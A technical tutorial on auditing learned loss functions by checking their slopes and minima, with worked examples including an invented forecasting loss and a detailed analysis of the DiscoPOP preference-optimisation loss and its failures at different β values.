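# Auditing a learned loss function by examining its gradients and training against it

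## What a learned loss is and how it can reward the wrong thing

A loss function, or loss, is a formula that turns a machine-learning model's mistakes into a single number. Training changes the model to lower this number. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) gives the usual definition, in which the loss takes the true answer and the model's answer for one example and returns a value for how accurate the prediction was. When the model predicts a quantity, the common choice is squared error, which is the difference between the prediction and the true answer, multiplied by itself. When the model sorts things into classes, it is cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability.

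People wrote both of those formulas by hand. A *learned loss* is a training objective whose form or parameters come from optimisation or search. Researchers build such losses because a formula fitted to a family of tasks can train models faster, or to a better final result, than a general-purpose one. But the search keeps a loss because models trained on it did well, whether or not anyone understands the formula, so the loss may give an excellent score to predictions that are badly wrong.

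Auditing a learned loss means looking for such predictions before anyone relies on the loss. An auditor can examine its values and slopes for places where training would stop or go the wrong way. The auditor can also optimise hard against the loss and judge the result with an *independent measure*, which is a measure of what people really want that was not used to produce the loss.

### Gradient descent inside a second optimisation

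A neural network has adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the symbol θ stands for collectively. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope,

θ_new = θ − α ∇L(θ),

and repeats this many times. The learning rate α sets the length of the step. Suppose θ is a single number that serves directly as the prediction, and it is 3 too high. Squared error has slope 2 × 3 = 6 there, so with α = 0.1 one update lowers the prediction by 0.6. The update uses the slope at the model's present position and nothing else. The loss could do anything at all a short distance away without altering the step.

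To learn a loss, researchers put this procedure inside another one. Let L_φ be a loss with adjustable parameters φ of its own. In the *inner loop*, a model trains on L_φ with the update θ_new = θ − α ∇L_φ(θ). In the *outer loop*, a *task metric* T scores the trained model, and φ changes according to the score. Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, make the outer change by gradient descent too, φ_new = φ − η ∇_φ T(θ_new), where η is a second learning rate. T does not contain φ directly. It depends on φ because a different φ would have produced a different θ_new, and the chain rule carries the slope back through the inner update:

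∇_φ T(θ_new) = −α ∇_φ∇_θ L_φ(θ) · ∇_θ T(θ_new).

The learned loss enters this expression only through its slope at θ, the point the inner-loop model had reached. Searches that use no gradients have a similar limit, because they evaluate a loss only by the results of the models trained on it. *Meta-learning to Optimise* (Gao, 2023) describes one such search, CMA-ES, which draws a batch of candidate losses at random, trains a model on each, and shifts the next batch towards the candidates whose models did best.

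A learned loss can be a readable formula, like those Raymond's search builds from the prediction, the target, the constants +1 and −1, and twelve operations such as addition, squaring and the logarithm. Other methods fix the formula's shape, for instance as a polynomial, and tune the coefficients. Bechtle and colleagues' method, ML3, uses a small neural network as the loss. A reward model, which is a network fitted to human judgements of a language model's answers, is also a learned loss once its sign is reversed, because training raises its score instead of lowering it. The approach now extends beyond losses. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a machine discover an update rule for reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), and they suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of such algorithms.

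### What the outer loop leaves unchecked

The outer loop produces its loss using certain tasks, models, starting points, settings and lengths of training, which together make up the *meta-training regime*. The *training horizon*, the number of inner-loop updates that each model receives while the loss is being learned, is often much shorter than a real training run, because every trial of a candidate loss requires a training run. Raymond finds that partial training sessions are the most common in the literature. The simplest version of ML3 draws a new random model and gives it one update before adjusting φ. Gao warns that cutting the inner loop short biases the result towards losses that bring quick improvement. Models a few updates away from a random start also produce a limited range of errors, so the task metric provides information about the slopes of L_φ only in that range.

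Outside the range, behaviour depends on the form of the loss. A polynomial's coefficients determine its values there, while a neural network extrapolates in ways that no designer chose. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much the form can matter. It compares several ways of learning a penalty term for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method; the penalty discourages large changes to the model's rule for choosing actions. The researchers learned the penalty on a simulated walking robot or on a set of miniature Atari games, then tested it in other environments. Formulas proposed by a language model did significantly worse than the rest in the original environments but best in the new ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to the formulas being close to PPO's hand-written penalty, which the language model had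 started from. If they are right, the formulas behaved well in the new environments because they still worked much like a well-tried one. Each learning method was run with only one random seed, so the ranking is only suggestive.

Theory gives limited help here. According to Gao, the available guarantees assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, and analysis beyond that assumption is "not well-developed". *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since addressed the case where the test environment differs from the training environment. Even within one distribution, according to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), what the outer loop learns can overfit the training tasks so closely that it doesn't help on others. All these works concern error over whole tasks, and a loss can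 do well by that measure and still have a bad minimum that few models reach.

A learned loss that no one has checked may still be a good one. Bechtle and colleagues' learned losses trained models better than the ordinary task loss did on regression and digit-recognition tasks from outside the training distribution.

### A loss with a second minimum

An invented case makes the danger concrete. Suppose a model predicts by how many degrees tomorrow's temperature will depart from the seasonal average. Let r be the prediction minus the true value, and suppose that a search with squared error as its task metric returned

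L(r) = r² (1 − r²/20)².

This expands to r² − r⁴/10 + r⁶/400. For |r| up to 1, the squared bracket lies between 0.9025 and 1, so L stays within 10% of squared error. Suppose also that the search used data from a weather station on a mild island, where departures never exceed one degree, and models whose first predictions are zero. Every error in the inner loop then starts at one degree or less.

Differentiating L gives its slope:

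L′(r) = 2r (1 − r²/20)(1 − 3r²/20).

The slope is zero where any of the three factors is zero. The first factor gives r = 0. The last gives r² = 20/3, or |r| = 2.58, where L peaks at 2.96. The middle factor gives r² = 20, or |r| = 4.47, where the bracket in L is zero and so the loss is again 0. L is a square and cannot be negative, so no prediction can score better than one that is off by 4.47 degrees. The table gives values for positive errors; negative errors mirror them.

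| Error r | L(r) | Squared error | Slope of L | Where small downhill steps lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.62 | to 0 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 4 | 1.28 | to 0 |
| 2.58 | 2.96 | 6.67 | 0 | nowhere |
| 3 | 2.72 | 9 | −1.16 | to 4.47 |
| 4.47 | 0 | 20 | 0 | nowhere |
| 6 | 23.04 | 36 | 42.24 | to 4.47 |

The points at ±4.47 are *spurious minima*, which are minima of the learned loss that are not the intended optimum. Between 2.58 and 4.47 the loss has a *misdirected gradient*, one whose descent direction leads away from the intended optimum. If a prediction starts 3 degrees too high, ten gradient descent updates with α = 0.1 increase the error to 4.47. L falls from 2.72 almost to zero while the squared error rises from 9 to 20, so anyone watching only the loss would think training had gone well.

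A *flat region* is where the learned loss has almost no gradient, so training stalls whether or not the model is good. L has a narrow flat region around its peak at |r| = 2.58. Within 0.05 of the peak, the size of its slope is below 0.14, compared with about 5 for squared error. Flat regions can be far wider. The Geman–McClure loss r²/(δ + r²), a hand-written loss in Raymond's list, levels off as errors grow. With δ = 1 and an error of 10, its slope is about 0.002, compared with 20 for squared error.

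None of this would show at the island station. For a prediction adjusted directly, L′(r) = k r with k = 2(1 − r²/20)(1 − 3r²/20), so one update turns the error r into (1 − αk) r. When |r| is below 2.58, k is above 0 and at most 2. Any learning rate α below 1 then keeps 1 − αk between −1 and 1, so the error shrinks at every step. An error that starts at one degree therefore never comes near 4.47, even after a million updates. The outer loop also gets hardly any signal. Starting from an error of 1 with α = 0.1, thirty updates leave an error of 0.0014 under L and 0.0012 under squared error, a difference that random variation between training runs could easily hide.

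### Two ways to find it

An auditor can check a loss's slopes without a model by working in *prediction space*, the space of model outputs. There the auditor can evaluate the loss and its slope for any prediction, including those no model has yet made. A sound loss for this task should slope downhill towards zero error from both sides. Evaluating L′ every half degree from −6 to 6 reveals the fault, because on the positive side the sign flips between 2.5 and 3 and flips back between 4 and 4.5. The same check from −2 to 2 misses it. With a formula this short, the auditor can solve L′(r) = 0 instead of using a grid, but this is seldom possible when the loss is itself a neural network.

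An auditor can also run direct optimisation in prediction space by picking starting predictions, running gradient descent on L, and checking the end points against an independent measure, here the distance from a fresh thermometer reading. A prediction that starts 3 degrees out ends 4.47 degrees out with a loss near zero. This indicates an *exploitable minimum*, a region of low learned loss that an optimiser can reach and that scores badly on the independent measure. The loss alone determines whether a minimum is spurious, but whether it is exploitable also depends on where the optimiser starts and how it moves. With a starting error of 6 and α = 0.1, the slope is so steep that the first update jumps over the second minimum to an error of 1.78, and the error then settles at zero. An audit that used only this start and learning rate would have passed the loss.

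The version that takes more compute trains *fresh models*, which are newly initialised and took no part in producing the loss. On the island this would reveal nothing, for the reason just derived. It might reveal a problem at a station in the middle of a continent, where departures of several degrees are common. If a fresh model predicts zero on a day that turns out 3 degrees warmer than average, r = −3. L pushes that error towards −4.47, which means a forecast of about 1.5 degrees below average. In a real network all the days share the same parameters, and days with small errors push the model in the right direction, so the outcome depends on the mix of small and large errors. Retraining therefore tests what happens to actual models, while the test in prediction space shows what the loss would permit if nothing else constrained the predictions.

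### Where the fault lies

Not every bad result of training is the fault of the learned loss, and the possible faults call for different repairs.

L departs from the task metric at its second minimum, where it gives a 4.47-degree error a score of 0 and squared error gives it 20. Hand-written losses depart from their metrics too. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* notes that most training assumes a fixed loss is a good proxy for the evaluation metric, and it presents a method that learns an adaptive loss to optimise the metric directly. Some departures are deliberate, because the metric itself can be hard to train on. Raymond plots the error rate of a simple classifier, the share of examples it gets wrong, and finds a surface with so many flat spots that gradient methods are useless on it. Cross-entropy gives a surface that gradient descent can handle, though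 its lowest point falls at a slightly different parameter value. An auditor therefore cannot condemn a learned loss merely because it disagrees with the metric. Whether a disagreement matters depends on where the minima lie and which way the slopes point, and L's 10% shortfall at one degree does no damage.

The task metric can also differ from what people want, even when the loss matches it perfectly. Suppose the forecasts exist to warn fruit growers of frost. Squared error penalizes a two-degree miss in July as much as one on a night near freezing, and so would a loss that reproduced it exactly. Raymond writes that when a loss function misstates the goal, the blame belongs to whoever specified it. When the loss is learned, a person still makes that choice by picking the task metric, which in his method is typically squared error or cross-entropy. Comparing trained models on the task metric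 can never reveal this fault, so an audit needs a measure that was not used to learn the loss.

In the remaining case, the loss is sound but the optimiser fails. Bechtle and colleagues fit a wave sin(ωx) to data from a wave sin(νx), with ω as the only parameter. Squared error has the right minimum, at ω = ν, and as a function of the prediction it decreases towards the target from every direction. But as a function of ω it has many local minima, where gradient descent is prone to stop. With x spread evenly from −1 to 1, the overlap of the two waves contributes a term sin(ω − ν)/(ω − ν), which oscillates as ω moves away from ν.

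Comparing the loss at the point where training stopped with the loss at a known good solution helps to distinguish these last cases from a faulty loss. For the wave, squared error is higher at the dip than at ω = ν, so the loss ranks the two correctly and the search got stuck. L is 0 at both points, although the error is 4.47 at the first and 0 at the second, so a better optimiser could not find a lower value. A higher loss at the stopping point does not fully rule out a faulty loss, because a spurious minimum can be higher than the true one and still trap gradient descent. The auditor then has to check the slopes in prediction space, where squared error passes for the wave and L would still fail.

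## Plotting a discovered loss and its slope

The forecasting loss with a second minimum at 4.47 degrees was an invented example, but DiscoPOP, a published learned loss, has the same kind of fault. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) obtained DiscoPOP by having a language model propose training objectives. Its formula depends on a single variable, so an auditor can plot all of it. The paper also reports the settings at which training failed, so the auditor can check the plot against them.

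### Reducing the loss to one variable

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The model starts as a copy of a fixed reference model. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The log-ratio difference is

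ρ = log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so ρ = 0 for every pair. Training should then raise ρ, because e^ρ is the factor by which training has changed the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. The loss is a function of x = βρ, where β is a positive setting that controls how closely the model is held to the reference. The standard hand-written method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the loss log(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps falling as x rises.

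To look for something better, Lu and colleagues showed GPT-4 four hand-written losses with their scores and asked it for the code of a new one. They checked that the code ran, used it to fine-tune a model with seven billion parameters, and gave GPT-4 the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which GPT-4 also grades the answers. MT-Bench was therefore the task metric. Each training run took about half an hour on eight A100 processors, and β was always 0.05. Among the roughly 100 candidates was the log-ratio modulated loss, which the team later named DiscoPOP:

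f(x) = (1 − w) log(1 + e^(−x)) + w e^(−x), where w = σ(x/τ) and τ = 0.05.

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which climbs from 0 to 1 as z increases. When x is well below zero, w is near 0 and the loss is almost the same as DPO's. When x is well above zero, w is near 1 and the exponential takes over. (One line of the paper prints the first weight with its sign reversed. The published code agrees with the form above, and an auditor should always check a printed formula against the code that does the training.)

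### Finding every zero of the slope

Both ingredients fall as x rises, but the blend does not have to. The exponential is larger than the DPO term at every x, so moving weight onto it adds to the loss. Differentiating shows the two effects separately:

f′(x) = (w(1 − w)/τ) [e^(−x) − log(1 + e^(−x))] − (1 − w) e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)) − w e^(−x).

The first term comes from the change in the weight and is always positive. The other two come from the slopes of the ingredients and are negative. At x = 0 the weight is one half, and the terms add up to 1.534 − 0.25 − 0.5 = +0.784.

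A grid of slopes can miss a fault that lies outside its range, as the check from −2 to 2 did for the forecasting loss. For DiscoPOP, a little algebra limits where the slope can be zero. When x is above 0.15, w exceeds 0.95, so the first term is smaller than w e^(−x) and the slope is negative. When x is below −0.2, w is so small that the DPO term's slope outweighs the first term, and the slope is again negative. Every zero must therefore lie between −0.2 and 0.15. A fine grid over that range shows two sign changes, and bisection locates them at x = −0.1186 and x = 0.0720.

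| x | DiscoPOP loss | Slope | Slope of DPO | Where small downhill steps lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.806 | −0.41 | −0.55 | up to −0.119 |
| −0.119 | 0.786 | 0 | −0.53 | nowhere |
| 0 | 0.847 | +0.78 | −0.50 | down to −0.119 |
| 0.05 | 0.875 | +0.29 | −0.49 | down to −0.119 |
| 0.072 | 0.878 | 0 | −0.48 | nowhere |
| 0.2 | 0.815 | −0.73 | −0.45 | onwards, without limit |

The point at −0.119 is a spurious minimum, because a model there has come to favour the rejected answer. It is only a local minimum, since the loss is lower still from x = 0.24 upwards. But training starts at x = 0, on the wrong side of the peak, where the gradient is misdirected. Gradient descent on a single pair would first make the rejected answer more likely and then settle at the spurious minimum.

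A batch of many pairs doesn't help with the first update, because all the pairs are at x = 0. Each contributes its gradient multiplied by +0.784, whereas DPO multiplies it by −0.5. The combined gradient therefore points exactly opposite to DPO's and is 1.57 times as long.

Lu and colleagues also noticed this oddity, though they describe it as "negative gradients at the starting point". Their formula gives a positive slope there, which makes the loss unusual because DPO's slope is negative everywhere.

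### Sweeping β

The formula contains β only through x, so changing β only stretches or compresses the curve along the ρ axis. Dividing the two zeros by β gives their positions in ρ. At β = 0.05, the minimum is at −2.4 and the peak is at 1.4. At β = 0.01, they are at −11.9 and 7.2.

A pair gets over the peak at β = 0.05 only if the odds of the chosen answer rise about fourfold relative to the reference model. At β = 0.01, they have to rise more than a thousandfold. Getting stuck in the minimum also does more harm at β = 0.01. The odds for a pair there are shifted towards the rejected answer by a factor of about 140,000, compared with 11 at β = 0.05.

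This suggests why training could escape at one setting and not at the other, though this explanation is an inference from the formula. All the pairs share the model's parameters, so an update computed from one batch also raises ρ for some other pairs and lowers it for others. After a few noisy updates, the pairs' values of ρ have spread out. Pairs that land beyond the peak have slopes in the right direction, and their updates can move other pairs the same way through the shared parameters.

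Suppose ρ is normally distributed across the pairs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. At β = 0.05, the average of f′ over that distribution is −0.14, so training moves towards the chosen answers on average. At β = 0.01, the same spread covers only a fifth as much of the x axis, and the average is +0.60, so training still moves away from the chosen answers. The average changes sign when the standard deviation of ρ is about 3 for β = 0.05 and about 15 for β = 0.01. A smaller β also shrinks every gradient, but AdamW, the optimiser that Lu and colleagues used, rescales its steps to compensate for most of that. Recording ρ for every pair during the first few hundred updates would show whether its standard deviation is close to 4.

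GPT-4's original code distorts a sweep over β because it computes the weight as σ(ρ), with no β in it. At β = 0.05 this equals σ(x/τ), but at any other β it has the same effect as setting τ equal to β, which changes the shape of the curve. At β = 0.01 the original code would put the zeros at ρ = −4.1 and 3.4. Lu and colleagues corrected the code before their sweep, so −11.9 and 7.2 are the figures to compare with their results.

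### What happened in training

The loss did well at β = 0.05. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares two models' answers, the model trained with DiscoPOP won 13.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 and the DPO model won 11.2%, with a standard error of about one point on each. On summaries of forum posts, DiscoPOP beat the human-preferred summary 87.6% of the time, slightly less often than DPO at 88.3%. GPT models judged both tests, as they had on MT-Bench, so neither is a fully independent measure.

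The film-review experiment comes closer to one. Lu and colleagues took a version of GPT-2, a small language model, that had already been tuned on film reviews, and trained it to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier scored the output. They repeated this at nine values of β with the same learning rate.

| β | Minimum, in ρ | Peak, in ρ | Result with DiscoPOP |
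|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | mostly negative reviews, reward about 0.15 |
| 0.025 | −4.7 | 2.9 | converged, better than DPO |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | converged, better than DPO |
| 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.72 | converged, better than DPO |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.07 | converged, with lower reward |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | collapsed |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.01 | collapsed |

The runs that converged had rewards of roughly 0.86 or more, far above the failed run's 0.15. The failed model had learned to write the kind of review that the training data marked as rejected. Lu and colleagues suggest that it was stuck in the local minimum on the left, which is consistent with the direction of the failure and the end of the sweep at which it occurred, but they did not confirm this. If they are right, the values of ρ in the failed model should cluster near −11.9, and a run started beyond the peak should succeed. They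 also point out that the search probably never used any β other than 0.05. Their prompt told GPT-4 that β was 0.05, and every candidate trained at that value, so nothing in the outer loop could have penalised a loss for failing at 0.01.

The collapses at 2.5 and 5 are harder to read from the plot. At those values the dip is less than a tenth of a unit wide in ρ, so almost any update would jump over it. Lu and colleagues saw the loss spike, after which it read zero and the model's outputs were no longer valid numbers. They suggest that a large gradient in the non-convex part may have caused this, and that gradient clipping (capping the size of each update's gradient) might help. But the steepest wrong-way slope is about 0.82 in x, and DPO's slope approaches 1 in size on a badly misranked pair, so steepness alone can't explain the collapses. How abruptly the slope reverses may matter more.

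Numerical overflow is another possible cause of the spike. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^(−x) overflows to infinity once x falls below about −88.7. By then w has been rounded to exactly zero, and zero times infinity is not a valid number. At β = 5, a single pair with ρ below about −17.7 would be enough to cause this, while at β = 0.05, ρ would have to fall below about −1,770. Mathematically, w e^(−x) tends to zero as x falls, so a plot of the formula would look smooth. This explanation is also an inference, and logging the lowest x before the spike would test it. Either way, an auditor should run the code at extreme inputs as well as plot the formula.

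### Does the dip help?

Sakana AI, which announced the work, presented the lack of convexity as one of the loss's interesting features. A convex loss's slope never decreases, which rules out a hump like the one at 0.072. Lu and colleagues think the shape may be useful because it adds randomness to training or introduces a curriculum, an order in which the model learns from different examples. They also propose that mislabelled pairs settle in the dip under DiscoPOP, whereas DPO keeps pushing on them.

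To support this, the paper reports that only 1.35% of the film-review pairs lay between the minimum and the peak. The two reviews in those pairs were hard to tell apart, with sentiment scores that differed by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.86 over the whole training set. The paper gives the ends of the interval, −2.37 and 1.44, as values of βρ, but they match the formula only as values of ρ at β = 0.05. If the count used βρ, the interval was twenty times too wide and the true share is smaller than 1.35%.

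The minimum also affects more than 1.35% of pairs, because downhill steps lead to it from anywhere to the left of the peak, and a further 6.22% of pairs lay below the minimum. The paper's table gives those pairs a mean score difference of 4.09 and the pairs above the peak a mean of 1.14. These two entries appear to have been swapped, because the groups average out to the overall mean of 3.86 only if the values are exchanged. If so, the pairs below the minimum were nearly as hard to tell apart as those in the dip, which favours the hypothesis.

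It still doesn't show that the dip had any effect. A model trained with DPO would also be expected to have its smallest and most often negative values of ρ on pairs that barely differ, and the comparison includes no DPO model. Of the four losses whose training curves Lu and colleagues plotted, DiscoPOP had the worst accuracy on the preference pairs, as would be expected if some pairs had settled on the wrong side.

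Good results evidently don't require a misdirected gradient. PADLL, a loss from the same search, is DPO's loss with less weight on misranked pairs. Its slope has the right sign wherever it isn't zero, and it won 14.1% of its comparisons against GPT-4. Another loss from the search mixes the DPO and exponential terms in fixed equal parts, so it has no dip. It won only 10.3%, which seems to support DiscoPOP's moving weight. A cleaner test would keep DiscoPOP's formula and raise τ. The dip disappears once τ passes about 0.11, so training with τ = 0.12 and everything else unchanged would separate the effect of the dip from that of the blend.

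### Losses that exclude the dip

Later theory suggests that monotonicity is the property to examine, rather than convexity. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a non-convex preference loss can still fit into a framework built on proper losses, which are losses that reward truthful probabilities. They require the loss to be strictly monotonic, which for a loss like DiscoPOP means falling at every point as x rises. DiscoPOP fails this condition between −0.119 and 0.072. A loss can be non-convex without ever rising, so Lu and colleagues could be right that non-convexity is useful, and the dip could still be a defect.

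Zhou and colleagues note that some hand-written extensions of DPO break monotonicity by design. One of them, IPO, was among the four losses shown to GPT-4. It uses a squared error that is smallest at ρ = 1/(2β), which is 10 when β = 0.05. This minimum is well on the side of the chosen answer, so the turn in the curve keeps training from pushing ρ too high. An auditor who finds a point where the slope is zero has to check which side of the starting point it is on and whether the designer intended training to stop there.

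Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, define a whole family of losses with a known optimum. Their method, Bregman preference optimisation, works with R = e^(−x), which shrinks as the model comes to favour the chosen answer. The designer picks any strictly convex function h that can be differentiated twice with a continuous result, and the loss on a pair is

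h′(R) R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

One choice of h gives DPO, and a model with enough capacity reaches the same optimum under any choice. If judges pick the first answer with probability p, that optimum is σ(x) = p. The derivative of the loss with respect to R is R h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R², because the terms in h′(R) cancel. Kim and colleagues prove that this derivative is positive, so descent always lowers R on the observed pair and no member of the family can have a dip. For DiscoPOP the same derivative is −0.784 at R = 1, so DiscoPOP is outside the family.

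Although every h in the family gives the same optimum, the choice still matters in practice because it determines how much weight each pair receives. Kim and colleagues report that one member of the family improved on DPO in both win rate and answer diversity.

A search can have a similar restriction built in. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used evolution to learn objectives for simulated robots, with small neural networks representing the unknown functions. They allowed only non-negative weights and increasing activation functions, so the learned functions could never decrease, which ruled out anything like DiscoPOP's dip. In the settings where the search was run, the objectives it found beat the existing methods they tested. The learned functions can still level off, so an auditor would still want to plot the slope.

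A loss with no dip can still have an undesirable optimum. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) considers DPO on a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair. The only global minimum for such a dataset has ρ infinite on every pair. This agrees with the optimum σ(x) = p, because a pair with a single label looks like one on which all judges agree.

### Using the method on other losses

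The procedure works for any loss that depends on a few quantities. The auditor writes the loss in terms of those quantities, bounds the region in which the slope could change sign, and finds every zero of the slope inside it. The auditor then varies the settings, including values the search never used, to see how far the zeros lie from where training starts, and runs training at the settings where the plot predicts trouble. For DiscoPOP, the auditor would have started with β = 0.01, and could have flagged the loss from the slope at x = 0 alone, before the first half-hour run.

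PADLL shows why the plot should include the loss as well as its slope. The formula halves the loss when ρ is negative, so the loss jumps from 0.31 to 0.62 as ρ crosses zero from below. A search for zeros of the slope misses this jump, and gradient descent isn't affected by it because the slope has the right sign on both sides. But an optimiser that compares loss values would prefer a pair ranked slightly wrong to one ranked slightly right.

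More recent discovered objectives have more inputs. *AutoPref* (2026) describes an automatic search for preference objectives in route planning and similar problems. The objective it found for the travelling-salesman problem depends on the differences in log-probability and cost between two routes, and on how widely both quantities vary among the sampled routes. Plotting it would take several slices, each showing the slope against the log-probability difference with the other inputs held fixed. The weight on each comparison is one part to check first, because it depends on the size of the log-probability difference. If training differentiates through that weight, it adds a term to the slope of the same kind as the one behind DiscoPOP's dip.

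Reducing a loss to one variable also hides whatever that variable leaves out. Since ρ is a difference, it can rise while the probabilities of both answers fall, as long as the rejected one falls faster. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) studies this effect, called likelihood displacement. It plots the function that defines the penalty for moving away from the reference model, with the ratio of new to old probability on the horizontal axis. The further below 1 this function has its minimum, the more prone the method is to displacement. The minimum is at 0.37 for DPO and at 1 for the paper's proposed alternative. DPO's slope in ρ looks correct at every point, so an auditor who plotted only the loss against ρ would miss the problem.

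## Measuring gradients when the loss is a neural network

A neural-network loss can have far more inputs than DiscoPOP's single variable. In the reinforcement-learning version of ML3, Bechtle and colleagues feed the loss network the states a robot passes through, its actions and the probabilities of those actions. For one of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot, the state alone has 33 dimensions. A function with that many inputs can't be plotted, but automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, gives the gradient of the loss at any input, so an auditor can measure the gradient at thousands of chosen points.

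The chain rule separates the loss's share of the gradient from the model's. If f is the list of predictions and J is the matrix of rates at which each prediction changes with each parameter, then

∇_θ L = Jᵀ ∇_f L.

In prediction space, the auditor measures the factor ∇_f L alone.

### The angle to a trusted gradient

Let g_L be the gradient of the learned loss at some point and g_T the gradient there of an objective the auditor trusts, such as squared error. The cosine of the angle between them is

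cos = (g_L · g_T) / (‖g_L‖ ‖g_T‖),

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. A small step of −α g_L changes the trusted objective by about −α (g_L · g_T). When the cosine is negative, the step makes the trusted objective worse.

Take an invented loss on two predictions with errors a and b:

L(a, b) = a² + b² − ¾ a²b² + a⁴b⁴/64.

If either error is zero, the last two terms vanish and L equals squared error. At (2, 1.5), the gradient of L is (−0.22, −2.63) and that of squared error is (4, 3). Their dot product is −8.75 and their cosine is −0.66, so the angle between them is 132 degrees. One update with α = 0.1 moves the errors to (2.02, 1.76). L falls from 0.77 to 0.19, but squared error rises from 6.25 to 7.19. Descent is moving toward (2, 2), a spurious minimum where L is zero.

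| Errors (a, b) | Gradient of L | Cosine with squared error | Length relative to squared error | Where small downhill steps lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0.56, 0.56) | 1 | 0.28 | (0, 0) |
| (1.21, 1.21) | (0, 0) | undefined | 0 | nowhere |
| (1.5, 1) | (0.96, −1.06) | 0.15 | 0.40 | (2, 2) |
| (2, 1) | (1.5, −3) | 0 | 0.75 | (2, 2) |
| (2, 1.5) | (−0.22, −2.63) | −0.66 | 0.53 | (2, 2) |

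A positive cosine at one point does not guarantee that descent from there will reach the truth. In the row for (1.5, 1), the cosine is positive, so the first small step brings the predictions closer to the truth, but continued descent still ends at (2, 2). The results also depend on which points are sampled. If neither error exceeds 1, the cosine is positive everywhere except at the optimum, where it is undefined. The auditor therefore needs to sample points well outside the meta-training regime and should report the worst cosines as well as the average.

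The network that makes the predictions can also change the sign of the dot product between the two gradients. Suppose the second prediction responds twice as strongly to its parameter as the first does to its own. Then at (1.5, 1) the dot product is −5.6 in parameter space, compared with +0.77 in prediction space. Checking both spaces shows whether a bad angle comes from the loss alone or from its combination with the network.

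A negative cosine isn't always a fault. Raymond analyses a learned classification loss that gives the correct class a penalty of |log(φf)|, where f is the probability the model assigns to that class and φ is a learned number. With φ = 1.1, the penalty is lowest at f = 0.91. Above that value, its slope is opposite to cross-entropy's, so an auditor would measure a cosine of −1 on confident, correct predictions. Raymond interprets this as discouraging overconfidence, similar to label smoothing, a standard technique that sets the correct class's training target below 1. A useful loss also doesn't have to follow a familiar gradient closely. The gradients of Evolved Policy Gradients, a learned loss for reinforcement learning, had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with PPO's.

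### Size, curvature and slices

The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the auditor has to record ‖g_L‖ separately. At (1, 1) the invented loss's gradient points in exactly the right direction but is 28% as long as squared error's, and at (1.21, 1.21) it is zero. A constant shortfall is harmless because a larger learning rate makes up for it, but a shortfall in one region slows training only there.

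Where the gradient is zero, curvature tells a minimum from other stationary points. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. At (2, 2) they are 4 and 12, both positive, so the point is a minimum. At (1.21, 1.21) they are −3.2 and 4. That is a saddle, with the loss curving downwards along one direction and upwards along the other. For a large network the auditor can estimate the curvature along a chosen direction v of length 1 by comparing gradients on either side:

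vᵀHv ≈ v · [∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x − hv)] / 2h, for a small h.

Low-dimensional slices take even less computation. The auditor picks a point and a direction, then plots the loss along that line. For the invented loss, a slice along either axis through the correct answer is a perfect parabola, even though L has four spurious minima. A slice through the origin shows a downward turn only if it lies more than 22.5 degrees from both axes, so half of all random directions don't reveal the problem. With hundreds of predictions instead of two, a few random slices could easily miss a narrow fault.

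### How ML3 made a non-convex problem convex

The loss network in Bechtle and colleagues' supervised experiments has two hidden layers of 40 units. For regression, it receives only the target and the model's prediction. Its weights start at random, so its first gradients carry no information about the task. Any task information in later gradients comes from training in the outer loop.

Fitting sin(ωx) to data from sin(νx), where squared error has dips that trap gradient descent, shows how much the choice of task metric affects that direction. With 1,000 data points, Bechtle and colleagues used the known answer during meta-training, taking (ω − ν)² as the task metric. Let s be the slope of the learned loss with respect to ω, so that one inner update gives ω_new = ω − αs. The derivative of the task metric with respect to s is

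−2α(ω_new − ν).

The outer loop increases s when the updated frequency is too high, which pushes the model's frequency down, and decreases s when it is too low. This correction has the right sign at every frequency reached during meta-training. With ordinary squared error as the task metric, T, the corresponding derivative is −αT′(ω_new). T′ has the wrong sign on the far side of each dip, so the outer loop can train the new loss to push the frequency in the wrong direction there too.

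The results are consistent with this account. The loss learned with the true frequencies had a convex landscape in ω, and models trained on it outperformed models trained on squared error or on a loss learned from squared error. The loss network never took a frequency as input, so after meta-training it could be used to train a model without ν.

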